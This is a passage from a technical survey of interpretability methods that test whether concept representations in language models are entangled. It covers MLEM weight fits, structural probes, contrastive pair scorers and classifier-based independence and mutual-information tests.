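Changing both features in the same sense adds the two directions, and since they point partly the same way, the sentences end up far apart. Changing them in opposite senses subtracts one from the other, so much of the movement cancels. The MLEM coding does not distinguish the two cases. In a balanced sample they are equally common, so the average squared distance for pairs that differ in both features is 2. This equals the sum of the two separate effects, so a least-squares fit returns W₁₂ = 0. Two perpendicular directions, or two with a cosine of −0.6, would give the same W.

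All the published MLEM codings described above drop the sign, so in these balanced datasets the off-diagonal weights cannot be used to estimate the dot products between concept directions. An off-diagonal weight of zero therefore does not show that two features are geometrically separate.

The cancellation requires the two features to be independent in the sample. If each feature divides the sentences in half and the two have correlation r, least squares gives

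W₁₂ = (2r / (1 + r²)) (v₁·v₂)

With r = 0.3, the weight in the example is 0.33, and with r = −0.3 it is −0.33, although the directions are the same. Even a modest correlation therefore makes more than half of the dot product visible, with a sign that depends on the sample. The 2026 revision checks for correlated features by correlating their tables of pairwise differences. For features that divide the sentences in half, a correlation of r appears in those tables as r², so 0.3 appears as only 0.09. Correlating the feature values themselves would be a better check for this purpose.

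Training on ranks leaves W₁₂ even less certain. Suppose again two features, each with weight 1. Under the unsigned coding, any value of W₁₂ above −0.5 puts sentences that differ in both features farthest apart, so all these values produce the same ranking and the same Spearman correlation. More features, or features with more than two values, would narrow the range but would not generally determine a single value.

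The remedy is to code each difference as −1, 0 or 1 and fit by least squares. In the example, this gives

W₁₂ = (3.2 − 0.8)/4 = 0.6

which is the correct dot product. Reversing the order of the two sentences changes both signs and leaves their product the same, so the distance remains symmetric. Fitting signed differences to ranks would give only a range. The order 0.8 < 1 < 3.2 shows that the cosine is between 0.5 and 1. A feature with several unordered values, such as a choice among many verbs, would need a separate 0-or-1 entry for each value before the signs had any meaning.

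### What unsigned weights can detect

Under the unsigned coding, an off-diagonal weight still indicates whether differing in both features separates sentences by more or less than the sum of the two separate effects. In a balanced sample, the separation can be smaller than this sum because part of the activation depends on the combination of features. Suppose the activations in the example also have a perpendicular component that takes one value for negative past and positive present sentences, and another for the remaining two kinds. Changing one feature switches the component's value, but changing both does not. If a switch adds 0.25 to the squared distance, pairs that differ in one feature have a squared distance of 1.25, and pairs that differ in both still average 2. The fit then gives W₁₂ = (2 − 2.5)/2 = −0.25.

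This is a kind of entanglement too, because the effect of tense on the activation depends on sentiment. But a negative weight can also be an artifact of the fit. Sentences differ in many ways that the feature list leaves out, and this variation adds roughly the same amount n to every squared distance. A least-squares fit without a constant term counts n twice when it adds the two separate effects, which pushes W₁₂ down by n/2. Fitting to ranks avoids the problem, since adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change their order.

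The last word of the relative-clause sentences is another possible cause. Three of the four constructions end with a noun, but "The woman likes the girl who the queen sees" ends with a verb. The 43-model comparison takes each sentence's activation at the full stop, immediately after the last word. If a layer recorded only whether that word is a verb, with a squared distance of 1 between the two cases, pairs that differ only in clause type would average 0.5, because half of them include a sentence that ends with a verb. Pairs that differ only in attachment site, or in both features, would also average 0.5. The fit would then give each grammatical feature a weight of 0.5 and the combination a weight of −0.25, even though the layer represents neither feature.

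Signed coding would not help here, because the last word would produce a positive dot product and so a false match between the two grammatical features. The simplest solution is to add "ends with a verb" to the list of features, so that the fit can assign the distance to it. The last word cannot explain all the published results, because on its own it would make clause type and attachment site equally important, whereas clause type clearly dominates in one of the layers that Jalouzot and colleagues examine closely, in Pythia-6.9B.

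The conference paper on BERT offers better evidence about geometric overlap because it examines single units, the individual coordinates of the activation. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of the 768 units in layer 5 and grouped the units by their importance profiles. In one cluster, question versus statement was the main feature for all 258 units. In another, tense was the main feature for 130 of 136 units. The clusters for verb frequency and subject gender were more mixed, with those features being the main ones for 71 of 126 units and 11 of 20 units, respectively.

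If different features really use different units, their directions must be orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. Unsigned weights can even put a limit on the overlap. In the sum-of-directions model, the weight of feature k for a single unit is the square of vₖ's coordinate at that unit. If wⱼᵢ and wₖᵢ are the weights of two features at unit i, then

|vⱼ·vₖ| ≤ Σᵢ √(wⱼᵢwₖᵢ)

For the sentiment and tense directions above, the limit is √(1 × 0.36) + √(0 × 0.64) = 0.6, which happens to equal the true dot product. With many units, positive and negative terms could cancel in the dot product but not in the limit, so the limit might be far above the true dot product. A low limit would still be good evidence that the directions are separate, at least if the sum-of-directions model is roughly right.

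The published clusters suggest separation in layer 5 but do not measure it this way. A unit may have other features besides its main one, and small contributions across hundreds of units can add up. The 2024 version of the paper found no such specialisation after layer 5, apart from a cluster for question versus statement, but the abstract of the 2025 version describes specialised groups in all layers.

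### The structural probe and invented words

Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe is an older learned distance. It fits ‖B(h₁ − h₂)‖² to the number of steps between two words in a parse tree. Training minimises the absolute difference between the distance and the number of steps, averaged over the pairs of words in each sentence.

Suppose two words are two steps apart in the tree, and e₁ and e₂ are the displacements for those steps after multiplication by B. Each step should have squared length 1, and their sum should have squared length 2. Since ‖e₁ + e₂‖² = 1 + 1 + 2(e₁·e₂), this works only if the steps are perpendicular. Fitting squared distances therefore means finding an inner product that makes successive steps through the tree orthogonal. As with the cosines between concept directions, such an inner product nearly always exists, so a fit to one short sentence would prove very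 little. The evidence comes from testing a single B on many sentences that were not used to train the probe.

Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by joining the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the correct links that this tree contained. The best layer of BERT-large reached 82.5%. Linking each word to its neighbour gave 48.9%, and the strongest baseline, which passed word vectors through a network with random weights, gave 59.8%. BERT-large's lead of more than 20 points over that baseline suggested that its trained layers added information about syntax beyond what the words and their order provided.

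However, some of that information may have been about meaning. In ordinary text, words linked in the tree also tend to be related in meaning, as "dog" and "barked" are, so a probe can learn to place them close together without using the grammar of the sentence. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which are grammatical but replace meaningful words with invented ones. They trained the structural probe and one other probe on normal sentences and tested both on the nonsense sentences.

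Both probes did worse with every language model tested, including BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. In most cases the probes still beat the baselines, but by much less, and for BERT one probe lost 53% of its lead. The original scores had therefore overstated how well the probes isolated syntax, though the remaining lead is consistent with the activations containing some syntactic information.

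The invented words did not appear in the models' training data, so the score could also have dropped because the activations contain less syntactic information than usual, even if the probe reads it correctly. The drop alone does not show whether the probe relied on meaning or the model parses unfamiliar words badly. The relative-clause dataset avoids this problem by using familiar words and putting the same nouns in different roles. The woman can see the girl, or the girl can see the woman, so the meanings of the words do not indicate which is the subject. But results from such a narrow set of sentences are weak evidence about ordinary text, where grammar and meaning are correlated.

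The structural probe's distance can show that two words are linked, but not which one depends on the other or how. Taking the length of the difference between two activations discards its sign, much as the MLEM coding discards the sign of the difference between two features. *A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2024) introduced a probe that uses both the distance and the direction between two words' activations. It recovered the type and direction of the links, and substantially outperformed the structural probe.

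## Scorers trained to say whether two representations share a concept

Both of these learned distances need detailed information about each pair, either its differences in every linguistic feature or the number of steps between two words in a parse tree. A scorer can also learn from a single label per pair, 1 if the two inputs share a concept and 0 if they do not. To test for entanglement, such a scorer would ideally take two activations from an unaltered model and still work on concepts it was not trained on. No published scorer seems to meet both conditions. The closest work retrains the network that produces the representations, scores other relations between words, or starts from the output of an embedding model.

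### Contrastive training

The usual design passes both inputs through the same encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector. Researchers call it Siamese because the inputs go through identical copies of the network. The scorer then computes a distance D between the two vectors, often the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. Training minimises the contrastive loss

L = ½ [ y D² + (1 − y) max(0, m − D)² ]

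where y is the label and m is a margin. For a matching pair only the first term counts, and it pulls the vectors together. For a non-matching pair the second term pushes them apart until they are at distance m. With m = 0.5, a non-matching pair at distance 0.2 has a loss of 0.045, and one at distance 0.6 has a loss of zero and no further influence on training.

What the encoder learns therefore depends heavily on the choice of non-matching pairs, or negatives. Two random sentences about different concepts usually have few words in common, so an encoder can separate them by word overlap alone. Hard negatives are non-matching pairs whose sentences look alike, so training on them penalizes an encoder that relies on word overlap.

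Another common loss, InfoNCE, compares each correct match with a set of wrong candidates, usually the other items in the same training batch:

L = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s⁺ is the score of the correct match, the sum covers all the candidates, and τ sets the scale. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the loss unchanged. InfoNCE therefore trains the encoder to rank candidates for one input, but scores for different inputs need not be on the same scale. That mismatch is a problem for a yes-or-no test, which counts any pair closer than a fixed threshold as a match.

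### Word forms and meanings in CALE

A word can have several meanings, and several words can share one. Liétard and Loiseau (2025), in *CALE*, used this to separate a shared concept from a shared word. They took their examples from SemCor, a collection of English texts that labels words with their meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms into concepts. There are four kinds of pair:

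| | Same word | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | Two uses of "recognize" in the sense of telling things apart | "distinguish the different note values" and "recognize forms and shapes" |
| Different concepts | "recognize forms and shapes" and "recognize their autonomy" | Two unrelated words |

The dataset has 70,300 uses of 1,902 words, covering 5,899 concepts. Liétard and Loiseau tried to pair each use with four others, one of each kind, which gave 156,000 pairs for training, 20,000 for validation and 44,000 for testing. About 40% of the pairs are matches. They also reserved some words and concepts for the test set.

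They fine-tuned several encoders with the contrastive loss, including XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Tags in the sentence mark the word to compare, and the encoder averages its last layer over the whole sentence. (The paper prints the loss with cosine similarity in place of distance, presumably a notation error, since that loss would push matching pairs towards zero similarity.) They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the training and validation pairs. The results below are balanced accuracies in percent, which average the accuracies on matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing would score 50.

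| Method | All pairs | Same word | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: same word, same concept | 65.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| XLM-R layers 14–17, no fine-tuning | 70.9 | 59.1 | 68.4 |
| XL-LEXEME | 76.7 | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| CALE, from XLM-R | 79.3 | 65.9 | 86.4 |

XL-LEXEME is an earlier version of XLM-R that other researchers had fine-tuned only on pairs of uses of the same word.

CALE scores 79.3%, but the simple rule in the first row ignores context and still scores 65.1%, which gives it about half of CALE's lead over guessing. The rule doesn't help within either of the other two columns. For different words, CALE only has to tell synonyms from unrelated words, and a rough sense of the topic may be enough for that. Pairs with the same word are the harder test of meaning, and CALE scores only 65.9% on them. Fine-tuning improved on the middle layers of XLM-R by 18.0 points for different words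 but by only 6.8 points for the same word.

However, fine-tuning did correct a false match. In the original XLM-R, two different meanings of one word were closer on average than two synonyms, with cosine distances of 0.130 and 0.157. After fine-tuning, the synonyms were closer, at 0.269 compared with 0.343. Many pairs of different meanings of the same word were still close together. Liétard and Loiseau suspect that some of these meanings really are similar, since WordNet makes very fine distinctions. But they found a correlation of only 0.2 between distance and WordNet's measure of similarity, so this explains at most a small part of the problem.

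### False matches from shared words

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports the same false match in GPT-2 and several other language models. At every layer, activations for one word used in two senses were more alike than activations for two synonyms. In GPT-2 the paper's index of this effect fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, but stayed above zero in all the models.

To study whole sentences, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used triplets made up of an anchor, a paraphrase with different wording, and a distractor with similar wording but a different meaning. They tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, along with two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. The developers of embedding models train them specifically to place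 texts with similar meanings close together. A triplet counts as a success if

D(anchor, paraphrase) < min{ D(anchor, distractor), D(paraphrase, distractor) }

where D is the distance between sentence vectors scaled to length 1. If the three distances came in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed.

The distractors came from two datasets. CounterFact pairs each short prompt about a fact with ten prompts that contain the same question about other subjects. Rizwan and colleagues kept the five that shared the most word sequences with the anchor, for a total of 125,000 triplets from 5,000 facts. SugarCrepe++ has 4,752 image captions, with distractors that replace or swap an object or attribute, or replace a relation.

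| Dataset | Anchor | Change in the paraphrase | Change in the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | "Justin Fleming was originally from" | "native to" replaces "originally from" | Names Andrew Durante instead, in nearly the same wording |
| SugarCrepe++, relation replaced | "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." | The building becomes the subject and "contains" the motorcycle | "outside" replaces "inside" |
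| SugarCrepe++, objects swapped | "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." | The cupcake comes first, and "while holding" introduces the spoon | "holds" and "looks at" trade places, so the child now holds the cupcake |

In the last row, the anchor and the distractor contain exactly the same words, so averaging context-independent word vectors would place them at distance zero.

The pretrained and instruction-tuned models made errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. The embedding models separated paraphrases from distractors almost perfectly on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed, but still struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed. The paper shows the success rates only as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of training method from those of other differences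 between the models. Even KaLM, which is built on Gemma 3, has a different attention mechanism.

The near-perfect result on CounterFact may depend on shared words. The anchor and paraphrase both contain "Justin Fleming" and the distractor does not, so a scorer could pass by comparing names alone. Rizwan and colleagues similarly suspect that scorers trained this way learn the easiest signal. A researcher who tested only on CounterFact might conclude that training had removed the influence of wording.

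The errors peaked in the middle layers, where a linear probe also had the most trouble identifying the word at each position. So even if a probe cannot recover the words from a layer, shared wording may still affect distances there.

A scorer's false match on meaning can still reflect a real link inside the model. Rizwan and colleagues edited a model's weights to change individual facts, then asked it about unrelated facts. The most likely next word changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited one and 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Sentences that share words may therefore be linked inside the model even when their concepts are unrelated.

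Activations also contain information that is not in the wording alone. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested a fixed method for reading concepts from activations on 37 pairs of concepts whose names begin with the same token, which a direction based on the first token cannot distinguish. The method correctly identified both concepts in 26 pairs in Qwen3.6-27B and 25 in Llama-3.3-70B, while guessing would get about nine pairs right.

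*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) measured the contribution of wording more directly by comparing probes for the type of reasoning step in a text with classifiers that used only word counts. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.041 to 0.097, a modest gain which shows that the words carried much of the information. Researchers could test a pair scorer the same way, by training a second scorer on word counts from the same pairs and counting only the improvement over it as evidence about the activations.

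### Negated definitions

Negation is particularly difficult because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence while adding only one word. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, fine-tuned an encoder on 3.3 million pairs, each either two synonyms or a term and its dictionary definition. They removed the term from each definition so the encoder could not simply match the word. All the fine-tuned versions used the InfoNCE loss, and most also used a second loss for hard negatives. Five rules generated these negatives by altering correct definitions, for instance by negating them.

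Recall@10 in the table is the share of terms whose correct definition is among the ten highest-scoring candidates. The AUROC for negation is the probability that a correct definition scores higher than a negated one.

| Encoder | Recall@10 | AUROC for negation |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 0.657 | 0.528 |
| Fine-tuned with hard negatives | 0.651 | 0.984 |

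The two fine-tuned versions found definitions about equally well, but the one trained without hard negatives could barely tell a definition from its negation. Good retrieval is therefore poor evidence that a scorer can separate concepts. The second loss also seems to matter because it trains the level of each score as well as the ranking. When Mohr and colleagues put the hard negatives into the InfoNCE sum instead, the scores became much worse for yes-or-no decisions.

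The 0.984 probably overstates how well the encoder handles negation. The five stress tests in the paper appear to use the same five rules as the training negatives, so the encoder may have learned only that definitions with an added "not" are wrong. A better test would include correct definitions that contain a negation, such as "a man who is not married" for "bachelor". The results also come from a single training run per version.

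Training on synonyms and definitions can also make a scorer miss real matches. One of the tests measured how well the encoder found paraphrases of phrases such as "electric car", where the adjective implies a relation (a car powered by electricity). The original encoder ranked the right paraphrase first in 35.6% of cases, but a version fine-tuned with hard negatives did so in only 19.4%. So a low score does not show that two representations have nothing in common, since the scorer may have learned to ignore the kind of meaning they share.

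### Fine-tuned encoders and the original activations

CALE and the encoders in Mohr and colleagues' experiments have a more basic limitation as tests of entanglement. Fine-tuning changes the weights that turn text into vectors, so the score describes the new encoder, and the original activations may not have the same structure. A linear probe can only select and combine what is already in an activation, but a fine-tuned encoder processes the text again and can compute a distinction that the original model did not make. In the CALE table, only the XLM-R row with 70.9% describes activations from a model without this training.

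*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can completely hide the differences between models. The researchers took several models with different further training, including some degraded ones. They froze each model's weights, added the same small set of trainable weights, and trained these contrastively. The resulting scores no longer distinguished the degraded models from the others. Freezing the original weights is therefore not enough to keep those differences visible in the scores if the added weights can change the activations.

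Mohr and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly rearranges an existing space, because the effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions the vectors use, hardly changed (247.0 before and 247.2 after). But effective rank does not measure which distinctions those dimensions encode. The encoder failed the negation test before fine-tuning with hard negatives and scored almost perfectly afterward, and we can't tell from the effective rank whether the information about negation was already there.

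### Scorers on frozen activations

Researchers have trained pair scorers on frozen activations, but mostly for relations other than sameness. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published case. It applies the bilinear form to a model's representations of two words, with a separate trained matrix for each relation. It covers six relations, including synonymy, antonymy and category membership, with over 6.8 million examples.

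The models represented asymmetric relations, such as that between a category and a member, fairly distinctly, but represented symmetric ones, including synonymy, less well. This is discouraging for tests of entanglement because synonymy is the relation closest to sharing a concept. Cao and colleagues also found that in the causal model, which predicts each next word from the earlier ones, the word itself tended to matter more than its context. A high score from such a model could therefore depend heavily on the particular words.

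A scorer for a relation can also do well without comparing its inputs. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) used bilinear scorers on representations of people in invented families. If a family has three husbands, a scorer that picked one at random without using the wife's name would be right a third of the time, so the paper uses that accuracy as its baseline. A similar baseline for a same-concept scorer would be a version trained on only one of the two activations. If this version beats guessing, some concepts occur more often in matching pairs than in non-matching ones.

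Cao and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Ravichander and others. The scorer, a small neural network, took BERT's representations of two words and predicted whether the second named a category containing the first. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was new, but below 60%, close to guessing, when both words were new. It had apparently memorised facts about individual words, which is why accuracy on unseen concepts matters more than accuracy on new pairs of familiar ones.

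### Raw concatenation and interaction features

Ravichander's scorer received the two vectors joined end to end, or concatenated. Cao and colleagues object that this creates a new space of word pairs, whose geometry differs from the model's. Concatenation also limits linear scorers. Suppose each input is +1 if it contains a concept and −1 if it does not, and a linear scorer computes a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c. The matching pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have an average score of c, and so do the non-matching pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no choice of a and b can make matches score higher on average. The product h₁h₂ does distinguish them, since it is 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch. A network with a hidden layer can learn to approximate this product from concatenated vectors, but it may memorise words instead.

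*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer that gives each pair of words two scores. The similarity score is high for coffee and beer because both are drinks, and the relatedness score is high for coffee and mug because people use them together. The scorer takes as input word embeddings from the final output of an OpenAI text encoder, not the activations of a language model under study. It was trained on 71,346 word pairs with scores from three language models.

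For two embeddings e₁ and e₂, the input to the scorer is

[e₁; e₂; |e₁ − e₂|; e₁ ⊙ e₂]

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. The last two parts are interaction features, which give the network the differences and products directly. The table shows Spearman correlations with the target scores, first on 962 pairs involving 100 words that were not in the training data and then on TxThmNorms, an external set of 659 pairs rated by people.

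| Input | Unseen words: similarity | Unseen words: relatedness | Human ratings: similarity | Human ratings: relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With interaction features | 0.884 | 0.826 | 0.582 | 0.424 |
| Concatenation only | 0.712 | 0.684 | 0.606 | −0.006 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that interaction features are essential for generalising to new kinds of data. Their results support this for relatedness, where the correlation with human ratings disappears without these features. For similarity, concatenation did slightly better on the human ratings. The second row also comes from an earlier stage of development, so other differences between the scorers may have affected the results. A scorer with concatenated inputs still reached 0.684 for relatedness on unseen words from the same dataset, so testing only on that dataset would not have revealed its failure on the human ratings.

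The scorer also receives eight features from WordNet, one of which indicates whether the two words are synonyms. Removing them lowered the correlation between its scores and human similarity ratings from 0.582 to 0.496. The final version, retrained on better labels, reached 0.667, but a standard WordNet measure with no embeddings or training reached 0.620. The WordNet features make sense for a tool that rates word pairs, but in a test of entanglement they would create false matches, because the scorer could rate two concepts as similar based on those features alone.

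## Independence tests that train a scorer on matched and shuffled pairs

The scorers in the previous section needed labels for which pairs share a concept. A scorer that takes two concept scores as input doesn't, because its training pairs can be built from the sentences themselves. For example, the negative-sentiment and past-tense scores of one sentence form a matched pair, while a negative-sentiment score from one sentence and a past-tense score from another form an unmatched pair. If the scorer can distinguish matched from unmatched pairs on new sentences, the two concepts are statistically entangled over that set of sentences.

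### The procedure

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. A researcher trains a classifier to tell the sets apart, and accuracy above chance on held-out data is evidence that the distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain that the same method can test whether two variables are independent by comparing the observed pairs with randomly re-paired ones. The version below adapts the method to two concept directions and is not a published protocol.

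1. Compute the concept scores a = s_neg(x) and b = s_past(x) for every sentence, using directions fitted on other sentences.
2. Split the sentences into a training set and a test set.
3. Within each set, keep the pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) as matched pairs, then shuffle the b values among the sentences to make unmatched pairs.
4. Train a scorer, such as a small neural network, to estimate the probability that a pair is matched.
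5. Measure its accuracy on the test pairs.
6. Shuffle the b values of the test sentences, so that even the "matched" pairs are random, and measure the accuracy again. Many repetitions give the null distribution.

With R shuffled runs, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real pairing) / (1 + R). Shuffling leaves the overall distributions of a and b unchanged, so a scorer that used only one of the two numbers would stay at chance. This removes one kind of false match that affects scorers trained on labelled pairs.

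Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a simpler null distribution, in which the scorer has a 50% chance of classifying each test pair correctly. With 1,000 pairs, the accuracy then has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. This assumes the pairs are independent, but here the shuffled pairs reuse the numbers in the matched ones. If a and b are independent, the reuse can only make the accuracy vary less, so a test using the simpler null is conservative and less sensitive than one using the permutation null.

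### The ideal scorer and mutual information

Suppose half the pairs are matched. Matched pairs have the joint density p(a, b), and shuffled pairs have the density p(a)p(b). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pair is matched is

p(a, b) / [p(a, b) + p(a)p(b)]

and the logarithm of the odds is

s\*(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) ]

This is the ideal score. It is positive for combinations of a and b that occur more often than independence would predict, and zero everywhere if a and b are independent. Its average over matched pairs is the mutual information I(a; b), which measures how much knowing either a or b reduces uncertainty about the other. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

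For two normally distributed scores with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8 this is 0.51 nats, and the ideal score is

s\*(a, b) = 0.51 + 2.22ab − 0.89(a² + b²)

| Scores (a, b) | Ideal score | Probability that the pair is matched |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.29 | 90.8% |
| (1, 1) | 0.96 | 72.2% |
| (0, 0) | 0.51 | 62.5% |
| (1, −1) | −3.49 | 3.0% |

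Even this ideal scorer classifies only about 69% of pairs correctly, because many shuffled pairs look like plausible matches. Accuracy not far above 50% can therefore go with a strong dependence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the chance of detecting a dependence:

Φ( [ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2] / √(¼ − ε²) )

Here ε is the amount by which the scorer's accuracy exceeds one half, n is the number of test pairs, α is the accepted false positive rate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scorer is 69% accurate and α = 0.05, 100 test pairs give a 99% chance of detecting dependence.

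Weak dependence is much harder to detect this way. A correlation of 0.1 limits accuracy to 51.6%, so an 80% chance of detection requires about 6,000 test pairs from 3,000 sentences, plus more for training. A one-sided test of correlation would need about 600 sentences. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) says classifier tests are weak because they reserve some data for training and because they use accuracy, which only counts right and wrong answers. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead uses the classifier's probabilities, which approximates a likelihood-ratio test. For concept scores, that would mean comparing the average log odds with the permutation null.

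### Dependence without correlation

A trained scorer can detect relations that correlation misses. Let a be a standard normal score and let b = a² − 1. Both have mean 0, and their covariance is E[a³ − a] = 0, even though a completely determines b.

The product ab averages zero for both matched and shuffled pairs, so a scorer based on it would not separate their averages. A scorer that checks whether b is close to a² − 1 would identify nearly every pair correctly. The mutual information between a and b is infinite because matched pairs lie exactly on the curve b = a² − 1, which shuffled pairs almost never hit.

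Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran a noisy version of this kind of example, with x drawn from a standard normal distribution and y = cos(δx) plus noise. The correlation is again zero, because x and −x give the same cosine. They compared two kernel-based tests with two classifiers, a network with 20 hidden units and a nearest-neighbour method. The network needed the fewest samples, while the nearest-neighbour classifier performed best when the cosine oscillated quickly. The choice of scorer therefore affects which dependences the test can find, so accuracy at chance does not prove independence.

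A small text classifier, made as an interpretability puzzle, stored two features in a similar way. The classifier recognised eight features of short texts, including whether they mentioned food and whether they mentioned a country. In one 64-dimensional layer, a linear probe for "country" had an AUROC of 0.487, about chance, but a small neural network reached 0.987. Both features used the direction for food. A positive projection meant the text mentioned food, and a projection close to zero, on either side, meant it mentioned a country. The squared projection alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

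The two labels were practically independent:

| | No food | Food |
|---|---|---|
| No country | 368 | 386 |
| Country | 381 | 365 |

If a researcher took the projection as the score for food and its square as the score for country, a nonlinear scorer would detect that the food score determines the country score. This dependence comes from how the classifier stores the features, since the labels are nearly independent. But if the researcher used the linear probe for country, its score would contain almost no information about country, and the test could miss the shared direction.

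### Estimating mutual information

A significant result shows that two scores are dependent but not how strongly. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced a method called MINE that estimates the strength by training a network T to maximise

E_matched[T(a, b)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(a, b)]

For any T, this is at most the mutual information, and it reaches that value when T equals the ideal score plus any constant. In the Gaussian example, if that constant is zero, the first term is 0.51 and the second is log 1 = 0. In practice, the network trains on small batches, and re-pairing the values within each batch produces the shuffled pairs. Taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the gradients, and Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over batches.

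On two Gaussian variables, MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method both gave estimates almost indistinguishable from the true values. With 20-dimensional variables, MINE was clearly better. Its estimates were also similar whether one variable was a linear, cubic or sine function of the other, given the same amount of noise.

InfoNCE, the contrastive loss from the previous section, gives another lower bound. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018), the scorer has to pick the match for a from N candidate values of b, and the bound is

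I(a; b) ≥ log N − L

where L is the average loss. Random guessing gives L = log N and a bound of zero. Since the loss is never negative, the bound can never exceed log N, however strong the dependence. With 8 candidates the ceiling is 2.1 nats, and with 512 it is 6.2.

*Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) attributes much of InfoNCE's success to its estimates varying less than those of competing methods. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains that the best InfoNCE scorer equals the ideal score plus an arbitrary function of the input being matched, so its scores for different inputs need not be comparable. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argued that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their modified version gave more accurate estimates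 but did not improve the representations trained with such losses, so a scorer can be useful without being a good measure of dependence.

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a more general limit, which holds whatever loss is used. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from n samples, and the bound is correct with 99% probability for any distribution. If n is at least 50, the bound will be no higher than 2 ln n + 5 nats with at least 96% probability.

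The reason is easiest to see in MINE's formula, whose second term averages exp T over shuffled pairs. Rare pairs with very high scores can dominate this average, and a sample can easily miss them, since an event with probability 1/n has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in n samples. Suppose a scorer gives 20 to all 1,000 matched pairs and 0 to all 1,000 shuffled ones. The estimate is then 20 nats, but the researcher can't rule out that one in every 1,000 shuffled pairs would also score 20, which would lower the true value of the formula to about ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

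McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a theorem that MINE is guaranteed to give an accurate estimate from a moderate number of samples. The number required grows exponentially with the largest score the network can give. They propose a different estimator, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It can give realistic values when the mutual information is large, but these values aren't guaranteed to be either upper or lower bounds on the mutual information.

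These limits seldom matter when testing two concept scores for dependence, because 0.51 nats is far below them and the test only has to rule out zero. They matter more for whole activations, where twenty independent pairs of coordinates, each with correlation 0.8, would have 10.2 nats of mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information, which would mean about 27,000 samples here. The limits also apply to exact relations such as b = a² − 1, where the mutual information is infinite and any finite estimate reflects the method and the sample size.

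### Kernel tests and testing by betting

Other independence tests use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)²/2ℓ²), in which ℓ sets how close two values must be to count as similar. Given some matched pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), a researcher can score a new pair by

ρ(a, b) = mean[k(a, aᵢ) k(b, bᵢ)] − mean[k(a, aᵢ)] × mean[k(b, bᵢ)]

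The first term is high if similar pairs have occurred before, and the second is the value expected under independence. The score is roughly a smoothed version of p(a, b) − p(a)p(b), whereas the classifier's ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio of p(a, b) to p(a)p(b). In a learned-kernel test, the researcher also tunes the kernel before testing on other data, for example by choosing the ℓ that best separates matched from shuffled training pairs. One of the kernel tests in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's comparison similarly optimises the points at which it compares the two distributions.

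Teneggi and Sulam, who showed that orthogonal directions can have dependent scores, use this kernel score to bet against the null hypothesis that a classifier's output is independent of a concept score. If the classifier is linear, both are projections of the activation, so the same test would work for two concept directions.

The bettor starts with wealth of 1 and takes two new inputs in each round. Swapping their b values produces two unmatched pairs, and the payoff is

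κ = tanh[ ρ(a₁, b₁) + ρ(a₂, b₂) − ρ(a₁, b₂) − ρ(a₂, b₁) ]

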